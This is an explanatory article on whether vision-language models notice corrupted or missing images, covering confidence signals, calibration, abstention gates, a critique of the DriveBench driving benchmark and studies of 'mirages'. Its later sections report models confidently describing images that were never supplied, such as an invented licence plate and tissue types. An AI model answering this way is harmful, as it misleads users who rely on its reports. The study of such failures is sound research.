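# Whether vision-language models can tell that their images are corrupted, and whether that can govern when they answer

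## What it means for a model to notice a bad image

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about medical scans, and researchers test them on images from car cameras. Images often reach the model with detail missing because of fog, darkness, camera shake, dirt, a failing sensor or heavy compression, and sometimes no image arrives at all. Corruption is the general name for any such degradation between the scene and the model.

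A model given a corrupted image may report the problem, lower its confidence, decline to answer, or answer as it would have from a clear image. Corruption awareness means any measurable sign, in the model's output or internal values, that it has detected the corruption. The term implies nothing about experience. Saying that a model "notices" fog means that its behaviour differs measurably between foggy and clear images.

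### From pixels to an answer

Many current open models share the three-part design described in the Qwen3-VL technical report (Qwen, 2025). A vision encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, each summarising a small patch. A much smaller network, the merger, compresses every two-by-two block of those vectors into one visual token, a list of numbers as long as those the language model uses to represent pieces of words. The language model then processes the visual tokens and question tokens together. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL models enter the context "like the embedding of any other token". The idea goes back at least to LLaVA, the model in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which joined an existing image encoder to an existing language model with a single trainable matrix. The tutorial *From Pixels to Prompts*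 (2026) calls the result a sequence of "visual words".

The model then generates text as any language model does. It computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, uses the softmax function to convert the scores into probabilities that sum to one, picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

This procedure still produces an answer when the image is empty. A plain grey rectangle passes through the encoder and merger and yields as many visual tokens as any other image of its size, but those tokens carry no information about a scene. The output probabilities still sum to one, so some token is still ranked highest, and the language model has learned from text which continuations are likely. A model's language prior is what it can guess from the question and general knowledge without using the image. If the question is what colour a stop sign is, the most likely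 answer under the prior is "red", which will usually be right however foggy the image is.

A model that answers fluently about a missing image may be doing more than guessing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found leading commercial models describing images nobody had supplied, with no sign of uncertainty, and they warn that models can likewise answer without mentioning that an upload failed. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mirage Probes* that two mechanisms produce such answers. In one, the model answers from its language prior alone. In the other, it builds an internal representation of visual content that is not there and answers as if it were. They offer this as a hypothesis and leave the causal test to later work. If they are right, rewriting questions so that the text reveals less about the answer would fix only the reliance on the prior.

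### Four abilities that come apart

Suppose a car's software asks an onboard VLM questions about each camera frame, and it is raining hard. The model detects the corruption if it registers that the frame is degraded, and names it if it reports "heavy rain". A model can detect corruption but name it incorrectly, for instance by calling the picture unclear and attributing this to a dirty lens. This mistake matters because spraying the lens with a washer jet removes dirt but doesn't help with rain.

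Now the software asks whether the traffic light ahead is green. A lit signal is bright, so the camera may show it clearly even through heavy rain. The model answers correctly, and software that threw out every answer from a rainy frame would lose a good one. A few minutes later the rain has stopped, but the car hits a bump and one frame comes out slightly blurred. The software asks whether anyone is on the crossing. A distant pedestrian in dark clothes covers only a few pixels, the blur smears them into the road, and the model answers "no". Asked about the picture, it might reply, accurately, that the frame is a little blurred. Detecting and naming the blur would not help the car, which needed to know that this particular answer was unreliable.

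Even if the model attaches a low confidence to its "no", the car drives on if the software reads only the word. Acting on that information is another separate ability, and it often belongs to a gate outside the model. A gate is a rule that determines from a signal whether to use an answer, withhold it or pass the question to another system. In a car, a gate might trigger a fallback, such as slowing down or handing over to the driver.

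The order is not strict, since a model's confidence can fall on a hard image even when the model cannot name anything wrong with it. But the gap between detecting a bad image and judging whether an answer is reliable causes the most trouble, because reliability depends on both the image and the question. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) note in *Reliable Visual Question Answering* that an image and a question can each be ordinary alone but hard in combination.

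For the same reason, the strength of a corruption is a poor measure of how unreliable an answer is. Most studies grade strength on a scale that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced for image classifiers in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 types of corruption, covering noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each type has five levels of severity, but different types at the same level are not equally hard for a classifier. Fog often hides an object's class more than a change of brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a classifier's errors on each corruption by those of an older network, AlexNet, before averaging across corruptions.

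The five levels also have no physical unit. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) object that a severity of 3 in one software library does not match a severity of 3 in another, and that an engineer can't learn anything from either about a particular sensor or site. They add that ImageNet-C fog is a random cloud texture laid over the picture without regard to depth, whereas real fog obscures far objects more than near ones. "Severity 5" describes what a program did to the pixels and doesn't establish whether a pedestrian is still visible.

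### The signals and the access they require

Researchers have four main ways of drawing out a sign of awareness, and the ways do not all test the same ability.

| Signal | What the researcher reads | Access required | Ability it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | The reply to a question about the picture's quality | Text only | Detecting and naming the corruption |
| Stated confidence | A number or phrase the model gives when asked how sure it is | Text only | Knowing that an answer is unreliable |
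| Answer probability | The probability the model assigns to the tokens of its own answer | Token probabilities | Knowing that an answer is unreliable |
| Abstention | A refusal in free text, or the choice of an option such as "I cannot tell" | Text only | Knowing that an answer is unreliable, and acting on it |

Stated confidence looks like the simplest signal to collect. Fauzan and Surya ask the model to write a number from 0 to 100 on a new line after its answer. But the model generates this number token by token, just as it does the answer, and nothing in the architecture ties the number to the probabilities that produced the answer. Some models do not give a usable number at all.

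Two studies can both report "internal confidence" and mean different quantities, because answer probability is calculated in several ways. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) averages the probabilities of the tokens the model emitted, so a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 scores 0.8. The dip to 0.6 may reflect doubt about the picture or only a choice between "truck" and "lorry". Fauzan and Surya pose multiple-choice questions, take the probabilities of the option letters at the first token, and rescale them to sum to one. If the model puts 0.40 on A, 0.05 on B, 0.03 on C, 0.02 on D and the remaining 0.50 on tokens that are not options, the rescaled confidence in A is 0.80.

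Either version takes almost no extra computation for anyone who runs the model on their own hardware. Many commercial services return text without probabilities, and Ferdous notes that an earlier study of proprietary models had to rely on stated confidence for this reason. Researchers with full access to a model's weights can also record the network's intermediate values and train small classifiers, called probes, to read a property from them, as Ben-Levi and colleagues do. A probe needs labelled examples, and its success does not show that the model uses the same information to produce its text.

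Abstention is harder to interpret than the table suggests, because it depends on both what the model registers and how readily it declines to answer. Fauzan and Surya add the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" in one prompt and replace it with "I don't know" in another. If a model picks one and not the other on the same image, its abstention rate partly reflects the phrasing. A study that requires a letter from A to D and offers no such option cannot observe abstention.

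### Calibration and the separation of errors

A confidence signal can be good in two different ways. Its values can match how often the model's answers are correct, or it can give correct answers higher values than wrong ones.

Calibration concerns size: it is agreement between confidence and accuracy. In the illustration that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should turn out correct. The usual summary of how far a model departs from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

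ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Error-detection AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every correct answer received higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is the expected score if confidence were assigned at random. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model whose confidences all lie between 0.01 and 0.02 could still score 1.

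A hypothetical model that outputs "90%" after every answer shows how far ECE and AUROC can diverge. On 100 clear images, it gets 90 right. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence matches accuracy, so its ECE is 0, which is perfect calibration. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie. On 100 dark images, it gets 25 right. Its ECE rises to 0.65, the difference between 0.90 and 0.25, while its AUROC stays at 0.5. No confidence threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers on either set. As Ferdous points out, calibration error can make nearly constant stated confidence look good on easy images, even though it is uninformative.

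A second invented model gives the same answers, but its confidence is 90% on clear images and 25% on dark ones. Over all 200 images its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is about 0.83, so its confidence is a useful monitor for some purposes. Among the dark images alone, however, its AUROC is again 0.5, because its confidence only separates dark images from clear ones. In terms of the driving example, the model has detected the corruption, but its confidence doesn't show which answers the corruption spoiled. A study that pools clear and corrupted images into a single AUROC can hide this, so it matters whether a reported figure covers one condition or a mixture.

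AUROC has its own weakness when the task is easy, because it requires both right and wrong answers. If a model makes only two mistakes in 100 answers, its AUROC depends heavily on those two, and if it makes none, its AUROC is undefined.

### Gates, coverage and risk

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces the idea of letting a classifier decline to answer, known as the "reject option", to work by Chow in 1957. The field that studies it is now called selective prediction. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the idea to deep networks. One of its motivating examples is a driving network that disengages and alerts the human driver. It defines a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that gives an answer for each input and one that returns 1 to let the answer through or 0 to hold it back. In the simplest case, the second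 function returns 1 whenever confidence reaches a threshold.

Two numbers describe how such a gate performs. Coverage is the share of questions it lets the model answer, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a model gives ten answers with these confidences:

| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
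| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

With no threshold, coverage is 100% and risk is 30%. A threshold of 0.65 keeps seven answers, one of them wrong, so coverage is 70% and risk is about 14%. Raising the threshold to 0.88 increases the risk to 25%, because one of the four remaining answers is wrong. Risk reaches zero only when the threshold passes 0.90, where coverage is 30%. Compared with the 0.65 threshold, this removes one confident error but also three correct answers. Confident errors therefore make it hard to lower risk without losing much of the coverage. Whitehead and colleagues found that models with over 70% accuracy could answer fewer than 7.5% of questions at a 1% risk when their own probabilities served as the gate.

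The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Whitehead and colleagues propose a score that, in its simplest form, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −c for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average score for answering is p − c(1 − p), which beats abstaining only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). This break-even point is 0.5 when c = 1, about 0.91 when c = 10 and about 0.99 when c = 100. A threshold calculated this way requires calibrated confidence, meaning that answers given a confidence of 0.91 are right 91% of the time. If the threshold is instead tuned on labelled examples, the confidence scores only have to rank answers well.

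A common repair for badly sized confidence is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by one number, the temperature, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Engineers choose the temperature on held-out labelled data, and a value above 1 pulls overconfident probabilities down without changing which answer comes out on top. Whitehead and colleagues left the method out of their experiments on the ground that it does not alter the ranking of answers, and so leaves the trade between coverage and risk where it was. (With more than two options some reordering is mathematically possible, but nothing in the method aims at it.)

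Rescaling the stated confidence cannot help the model that always outputs "90%", because any rule that takes only that number as input must map every 0.90 to the same new value. If the new value is 0.25, it is calibrated on the dark images but 0.65 too low on the clear ones. If it is 0.575, the accuracy over both sets together, the pooled ECE is 0, but the confidence is 0.325 too low on every clear image and 0.325 too high on every dark one. The AUROC stays at 0.5 throughout because right and wrong answers still get the same number.

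Even when a signal separates errors from correct answers, a gate that uses it can fail when conditions change. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method takes a target risk and a labelled sample and finds a threshold that meets the target with high probability, but the guarantee assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. Guo and colleagues make the same assumption for their calibration methods, and it fails in fog or darkness. If an engineer tests the invented model on clear images and sets a threshold of 0.85, the gate lets every answer through, with a risk of 10% on clear images and 75% after dark.

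## DriveBench: driving questions on corrupted and blacked-out images

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (released January 2025, presented at ICCV 2025), Xie, Kong and colleagues asked whether VLMs base their explanations of driving decisions on the camera images or on general knowledge. Their benchmark, DriveBench, tests 12 models under 17 conditions: clean images, 15 kinds of corruption, and completely black images. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 59.0% of the multiple-choice perception questions correctly with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. People scored 93.3% with clean images.

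The DriveBench paper concludes that the models often answer from general knowledge, and that they are aware of corruption but acknowledge it only when a prompt mentions it. The evidence that they answer from general knowledge is good, at least for some of the models, but the evidence that they are aware of corruption they don't mention is much weaker. All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores describe that generation. Separate tests have since covered newer driving models.

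### The questions and the images

DriveBench takes its material from DriveLM, a set of questions and answers about nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from cars with six cameras. DriveBench uses 200 keyframes, each a single moment seen by all six cameras, which makes 1,200 images. Each image has one clean and 15 corrupted versions, for a total of 19,200. Of the benchmark's 20,498 questions, 1,261 are ordinary driving questions and 19,237 mention the corruption or ask about it.

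The ordinary questions cover four tasks. Perception questions ask how a particular object is moving or which objects matter, and prediction questions ask what the car should notice as it drives on. Planning questions ask for safe actions, and behaviour questions ask about the car's own steering and speed. Perception and behaviour each have 200 multiple-choice questions. The perception questions have three options and the behaviour questions have four, so random guessing would score about 33% and 25%. The remaining questions need free-text answers, which an older language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, marks out of 100 using a rubric.

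Software generated all the corruptions, in five groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Weather and light | Brightness, darkness, fog, snow, rain |
| External disturbance | Water splash, lens obstacle |
| Sensor failure | Camera crash, lost frame, colour saturation |
| Motion | Motion blur, zoom blur |
| Transmission | Bit errors, colour quantisation, H.265 video compression |

DriveBench makes fog by blending a layer of fractal noise over the picture. Fauzan and Surya object that such fog in ImageNet-C ignores depth, and their objection seems to apply here too. The camera-crash corruption turns the affected cameras' views black, and the lost-frame corruption blacks out frames at random. In the most extreme condition, which Xie and colleagues call "text-only", the models still receive a fully black image, and the question includes no warning that the image shows no scene.

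The standing instructions tell each model to act as a driving assistant, choose an option and explain the choice, and concentrate on objects and their motion. The multiple-choice perception questions offer "going ahead", "turn left" and "turn right", but no option for saying that the image is too poor to judge.

### Accuracy with and without a picture

The perception scores, in per cent, show how little fog changed for most models and how differently they responded to black images.

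| | Clean | Fog | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3 | 33.3 | not tested |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 59.5 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 61.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 59.5 | 56.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | 56.5 | 59.5 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 55.0 | 44.0 | 34.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 17.5 |
| Oryx-7B | 51.0 | 52.5 | 19.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
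| DriveLM | 40.0 | 46.5 | 23.0 |
| Dolphins | 7.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |

GPT-4o's scores on clean and black images differ by one answer out of 200. With 200 questions, a score near 59% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so this half-point difference is well within sampling error.

GPT-4o is not typical, though. Five of the 12 models lost 2.5 points or less of perception accuracy when the image was blacked out: GPT-4o, Phi-3.5, Qwen2-VL-7B and both sizes of LLaVA-1.5. Six others lost between 17 and 37 points. The remaining model, Dolphins, did very poorly under every condition, although it is one of two in the study trained specially for driving. The other is DriveLM, named after the dataset it trained on. Xie and colleagues write that "a large portion" of models show no clear degradation without visual information, which on perception accuracy means five of the 12.

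The human test used only 15 of the 200 keyframes, and every human percentage is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 answers per condition. If so, 93.3% means 14 right out of 15, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 70% to 99%, and the fog score means 5 out of 15. Each human score is therefore imprecise. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, however, human accuracy fell to about 61%, which is hard to attribute to chance. The corruptions removed information that people needed to answer, yet most of the models' scores barely changed.

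The behaviour questions add little on this point, because the models did badly on them even with clean images and so had little accuracy to lose when the images were removed. Guessing gives 25% on these questions, and GPT-4o scored 25.5% with clean images and 24.0% with black ones. Qwen2-VL-72B did better without an image (36.5%) than with one (23.0%).

### Where the right answers come from

Because cars mostly go straight, 78.6% of the answers to the behaviour questions in the DriveLM dataset are "Going Ahead", and the same answer dominates the perception questions. A model trained on such data can learn to give the most common answer without using the images. Xie and colleagues demonstrated this with the DriveLM model on the original, unbalanced perception questions. The model scored 95.6% with clean images and 90.7% when they replaced its visual features with zeros. They found a similar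 imbalance in BDD-X, another driving dataset, where most of the car's recorded actions are stopping or driving forward.

To reduce the imbalance, they chose the 200 keyframes to include more turns. They also removed questions that are hard to answer from a single frame, such as those that depend on earlier frames, a faint turn signal or a vehicle hidden behind another. The January version adds that they prioritized questions GPT-4o could interpret correctly. If anything, this should have raised GPT-4o's score on clean images, which makes it more surprising that it scored no higher on them than on black images.

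DriveBench deliberately kept "Going Ahead" as the most common answer to its rebalanced perception questions because it is the most common case on real roads. It is correct for half of the questions, so always answering "Going Ahead" scores 50%, which is a better baseline than the 33% expected from random guessing. Both LLaVA-1.5 models scored exactly 50.0% in all 17 conditions, and the DriveBench paper confirms that they gave that answer every time.

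The best score on clean images is only ten points above the 50% that a rule ignoring the images would get. GPT-4o therefore gained very little from the images, at least on questions of this kind, so the lack of loss when they were removed doesn't show that it is robust to a dead camera.

A model can also guess the answer from the question itself. DriveBench identifies an object by its camera and its coordinates, as in "the object at (480, 520)". In an example from Xie and colleagues, a model with no usable image reasons that these coordinates are near the centre of the picture, so the object is probably a vehicle on the road and therefore probably going ahead.

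To see how much the coordinates contributed, DriveBench tested Qwen2-VL-7B on a version of the questions that marked the object with a red box on the image instead. With black images, accuracy was 56.5% with coordinates and 50.0% without them, a difference of about 13 correct answers in 200. The model got half the questions right by answering "Going Ahead", so the imbalance in the answers contributed far more to its accuracy than the coordinates did.

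Two further checks in the supplement are less clear-cut than the paper suggests. When Qwen2-VL-7B also received earlier frames, it scored 61.0% with clean images and 51.5% with black ones. The paper reasonably takes the 51.5% as a sign that the model still relies on general knowledge, but the gap between clean and black images grew from 2.5 points without the earlier frames to 9.5 with them. The paper also tests four models on BDD-OIA, a different dataset of driving actions, where images apparently helped more than on DriveBench. Black images cut the F1 score (which penalises both missed and false answers) from 27.0 to 17.6 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 29.1 to 15.4 for Phi-3.5. Three of the four models scored exactly 15.44 with black images, as they would if each had given the same fixed answer.

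The free-text marks make the problem even harder to see. In one pair of examples, Qwen2-VL-72B explained that a car was in the lane ahead, moving with traffic, and gave a similar explanation for a black image. GPT-3.5-turbo scored both replies 75 out of 100. The marks also depend heavily on what information the marker has. One reply got 86 when the marker had only the rubric and the correct answer, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it had a description of the object too.

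### Telling the model that the image is bad

The results so far show that the models gave answers that didn't depend on the image, but not whether they detected that something was wrong with it. Xie and colleagues ran two tests of corruption awareness to find out.

In one test, which can be called the mention test, the question names the corruption. For instance, it asks about the important objects "in the snowy day" instead of the important objects in the scene. DriveBench compares perception accuracy with and without the mention, on the reasoning that a model that recognises the damage will be less willing to answer when the question mentions it. Since the questions have no "cannot tell" option, a refusal counts as a wrong answer and lowers accuracy.

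Accuracy mostly dropped. The table gives the change in percentage points for two corruptions and the average change over all 15, which is calculated from the published figures. The last column is for the naming test, described below.

| | Brightness mentioned | Fog mentioned | Average change, 15 corruptions | Naming test, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | −5.8 | −14.0 | −19.6 | 43.6 |
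| Qwen2-VL-7B | −9.7 | −9.5 | −10.3 | 46.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | −9.8 | −9.0 | −9.3 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4o | −8.7 | −9.0 | −8.0 | 40.4 |
| InternVL2-8B | −7.2 | −9.5 | −7.1 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | −6.7 | −9.5 | −6.1 | 52.1 |
| Phi-3 | −4.2 | −5.0 | −4.5 | 28.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 39.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.6 | 39.3 |
| Oryx-7B | not reported | not reported | not reported | 52.2 |
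| Dolphins | not reported | not reported | not reported | 19.5 |
| DriveLM | not reported | not reported | not reported | 18.2 |

The models' replies offer some support for the paper's interpretation. One model answered that it could not determine how the object was moving "given the camera crash corruption". LLaVA-NeXT's scores also support it. The model got 41.5% right on snowy images, but only about 10% when the prompt mentioned the snow. Random guessing among three options would have given 33%, so the model must often have declined to choose, or else chosen wrongly with unusual consistency. The paper gives examples of refusals but does not count them.

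Such a refusal doesn't show that the model detected the corruption. The phrase "camera crash corruption" came from the question, and a model that relied only on the question's text would respond the same way to a perfect image. Separating these explanations requires a control in which the question mentions fog but the image is clear. If mentioning fog lowered accuracy by nine points on foggy images and by one point on clear ones, the eight-point difference would be evidence that the image matters. If accuracy fell by nine points on both, the wording alone would explain the drop. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports such a control.

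The published figures allow a rougher check. Brightening barely damages these images. When the question didn't mention the brightening, GPT-4o scored 60.5% on brightened images, slightly above its score on clean ones. People scored 80% on brightened images and 33% on foggy ones. A model that declined to answer because it could see the damage should therefore lose far more points when the question mentions fog than when it mentions brightness. Six of the seven models that responded to the mention lost nearly the same amount in both cases, with differences under three points. Only LLaVA-NeXT lost clearly more in fog, and its largest loss (37 points) came with water splash, on which people did much better than in fog. Overall, the models seem to have reacted more to the wording of the question than to the image.

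Some results do favour awareness. Qwen2-VL-7B lost 20.9 points when the question mentioned a camera crash and 29.9 when it mentioned a lost frame, compared with 3 to 11 points for the other corruptions. Only these two corruptions can leave the model with a black image, so a model sensitive to its input should react most strongly to them. But they also have the most alarming names on the list, and without the control we can't tell whether the images or the names caused the larger drops.

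DriveBench also used GPT-4 to rewrite the questions, and the correct answers where necessary, so accuracy could have moved because the test changed. The two LLaVA-1.5 models provide a check because they always answer "Going Ahead", so their accuracy can change only if the share of questions with that answer changes. Their accuracy moved by identical amounts on nine of the 15 corruptions, and never by more than 2.6 points. The rewriting therefore probably shifted the test a little, but it can't account for drops of eight or ten points.

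The increases are harder to fit into Xie and colleagues' account, because a rise in accuracy cannot be a sign of models declining to answer. When the question mentioned the corruption, Phi-3 gained 17.9 points under bit errors, 8.7 in darkness and 8.3 with lost frames. Qwen2-VL-72B gained 11.0 with lost frames and 7.2 with camera crashes. Both models had done especially badly in these conditions when the question did not mention the corruption. Phi-3 had scored 36.0% under bit errors, well below the 50% that a constant answer would score. Xie and colleagues do not explain the increases, but the new wording may have pushed the models back towards "Going Ahead".

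Even clear evidence that models refuse would not be enough to design a gate. Accuracy falls only when a model gives up an answer that it would have got right. Useful refusals, which replace wrong answers, leave accuracy unchanged. The mention test therefore measures the harm of refusing but not the benefit. Some of the lost correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, which a careful driver might accept losing. DriveBench also doesn't record confidence, so it cannot show whether any signal separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

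### Asking the model to name the fault

The naming test is a direct, multiple-choice question about which corruption the image has. Average scores range from 18.2% for DriveLM to 52.2% for Oryx. GPT-4o scored highest of all the models on the planning questions but averaged 40.4% here, behind several much smaller open models.

The 40% average is hard to interpret because the study does not state how many options the question had, so the chance level is unknown. With four options, as in the behaviour questions, guessing would score 25% and DriveLM would be below chance. With all 15 corruptions as options, guessing would score 6.7% and every model would be above chance. DriveLM's low score doesn't help determine the number of options, because a model can score below chance by giving replies that match none of them. Dolphins scored 7% on perception questions that had only three options.

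Some results for individual types of corruption are too high to come from guessing, even if the questions had only two options. Qwen2-VL-7B got 76.7% right on weather and light, and LLaVA-1.5-13B got 79.8% on the two kinds of blur. In contrast, LLaVA-1.5-7B got only 10.2% on transmission errors. GPT-4o identified external disturbances, the kind of fault that a lens washer might clear, 29.3% of the time, and InternVL2 did best on them with 50.8%.

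The average weights the five groups equally, although they contain between two and five corruptions each. The sensor group also tests counting, because its questions on camera crashes and lost frames cover how many cameras had failed as well as what was wrong.

High scores in one group and low scores in another could come partly from a preference for certain labels. A model that often answers "fog" will do well on foggy images even if it can't tell fog from compression, and the published averages do not show how often each model chose each label wrongly. In the January version, Xie and colleagues also asked for free descriptions of the corrupted scenes, and GPT-4o scored between 55 and 62 out of 100 in each group. Those scores cover descriptions of both the objects and the damage, so they cannot settle whether label preference contributes to the differences between groups.

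More importantly for a monitor in a car, every image in the naming test was corrupted, and the question assumed that something was wrong. A model that reported a fault in every image could get a perfect score by naming the right fault each time, but it would then raise a false alarm on every clear frame of a drive. Testing detection requires clean images and a "nothing is wrong" option, so that researchers can count both missed faults and false alarms. The naming test measures how well a model can tell one fault from another, which is useful once something else has established that there is a fault. Xie and colleagues use this ability in roughly that way when they let InternVL2 choose an image-repair tool, a method they call Robust Agentic Utilization.

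### Aware but silent?

The best evidence for the paper's overall conclusion comes from LLaVA-1.5. Neither of its two sizes reacted when the question mentioned the corruption. Xie and colleagues consider whether the models cannot detect corruption, or detect it but answer from general knowledge anyway. They cite the naming test as evidence against the first explanation, since LLaVA-1.5-7B identified 69.7% of weather and light conditions and 71.3% of blurs. They also found that its perception answers were all "Going Ahead", whatever the picture showed.

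Unless a preference for certain labels explains the naming scores, information about fog and blur reached LLaVA-1.5's language model but had no effect on its answer to the driving question. In that case, the model can detect a bad image without using that fact when it answers. But LLaVA-1.5 also gave the same answer on clean images, so its behaviour is not specific to corruption. If a model's answers don't depend on the picture, they can't show whether it would have been more cautious with a bad one. The models that did respond to the picture would be better evidence, but for those the study has only the mention test and the naming scores.

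The claim that models acknowledge corruption only when prompted also needs a count of how often they mentioned it unprompted. They had the opportunity, because the instructions asked for an explanation with every choice. The rubric for multiple-choice questions reserves 15 of its 100 points for explanations that consider conditions such as weather or sensor limitations. DriveBench reports only total scores, and the separate points might not have been reliable anyway, because the reply that scored 75 on a black image received 10 of those 15 points without mentioning any such condition.

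In one DriveBench example, GPT-4o was asked for safe actions on a darkened image and replied that it was getting dark and that the car should have its headlights on. It took the darkness for evening, which is sensible for a driver, but software had darkened the image. Treating corruption as part of the scene can also mislead a model. Shown a picture with motion blur, GPT-4o predicted that the car was "driving fast". The caption attributes that tendency to the blur, but the model did not report any problem with the picture. The answer matched the recorded behaviour and got full marks, though it would have been wrong if the blur had come from a shaking camera on a slow car.

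It is also unclear how much a model's silence should count against it, because the instructions were to pick an option and to talk about objects and motion, with no mention of commenting on the images or declining to answer. A system prompt that allowed either might have produced different behaviour, but the study does not test one.

Some of the models may have been declining to answer without being prompted to. With black images, Phi-3, Oryx, DriveLM, InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL-72B all scored between 17.5% and 23.5% on three-option questions, lower than random guessing and far lower than always answering "Going Ahead". One explanation is that they favoured turns, which together make up the other half of the correct answers. Another is that they often replied that there was nothing to see, and the scoring marked those replies as errors. Scores on the free-text prediction questions make refusals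 more plausible. Between clean and black images, Qwen2-VL-72B fell from 49.4 to 5.6 out of 100 and DriveLM from 44.3 to 4.7, while GPT-4o fell only from 51.3 to 49.1. Scores near five suggest refusals because fluent but invented answers scored far higher elsewhere in the study.

If those low scores do reflect refusals, accuracy ranks the models in the wrong order for safety. Qwen2-VL-72B, which scored 23.5%, would have been correctly reporting that its camera was not working, while GPT-4o, which scored 59.5%, was describing traffic it could not see.

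## Missing images and unanswerable photographs

DriveBench scored refusals as wrong answers, so its results on black images can't show how often a model declined to answer. Later studies counted refusals directly, both when the image was missing and when a photograph didn't contain the answer. Models rarely declined unless the prompt encouraged them to, and with that encouragement they also refused some questions that were answerable from the image.

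### Images that never arrived

Asadi and colleagues tested whether models notice a missing image by writing 200 questions about images and sending them with no image attached. Their set, Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. The prompt contained only the question, so a model could say in its own words that the image was missing. GPT-5 then labelled a reply a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

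The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate reading "BYR 3342". When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Mirages became more frequent when Asadi and colleagues told the models to rely on the visual evidence, a common instruction in evaluations. Most models then produced them 90% to 100% of the time. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rate sharply. The models acknowledged the missing image more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the programming interface, but adding the same line in the apps raised their mirage rates to similar levels. Software that writes such a line before checking that the upload succeeded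 could therefore make a failed upload harder to catch.

The effect of telling a model that its image is missing is less clear. Asadi and colleagues tested this only with GPT-5.1, on three benchmarks, telling it that it had no image and should take its best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects. They take the drop as a sign that the model switches to a more cautious way of answering. But they didn't measure how often the model still described an image, and an instruction to guess makes a model less likely to decline to answer.

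Newer models sometimes point out that an image is missing, depending on the question. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) removed the images from 4,751 benchmark questions and sent the text to five models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On average, the models pointed out the missing image for 23% to 49% of questions in the five sets without answer options, and for 0% to 13% in the five sets that are mostly or entirely multiple-choice. Answer options may lead a model to pick one, though the sets also differ in subject. The averages include GPT-5.5, whose behaviour is hard to classify because it returned an empty reply to 79% of the questions without images and to 38% when the images were included.

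### Why models answer anyway

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way VLMs learn. Training rewards a model for assigning a high probability to the right answer, given an image and a question. A model that ignores the image can do nearly as well if the question alone usually reveals the answer. For ideal models, the cost of ignoring the image is the conditional mutual information between the answer A and the image V, given the question Q:

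I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows only the question, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also has the image. Suppose the image always determines the answer to a yes-or-no question. Ignoring the image then leaves one bit of uncertainty per question if half the answers are "yes", but only about 0.29 bits if 95% are "yes".

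Ahmed and colleagues add that training data always pair a question with a suitable image, so models are never penalised for answering when the image is black or unrelated. This explains why training fails to prevent mirages, but not why some models produce more than others.

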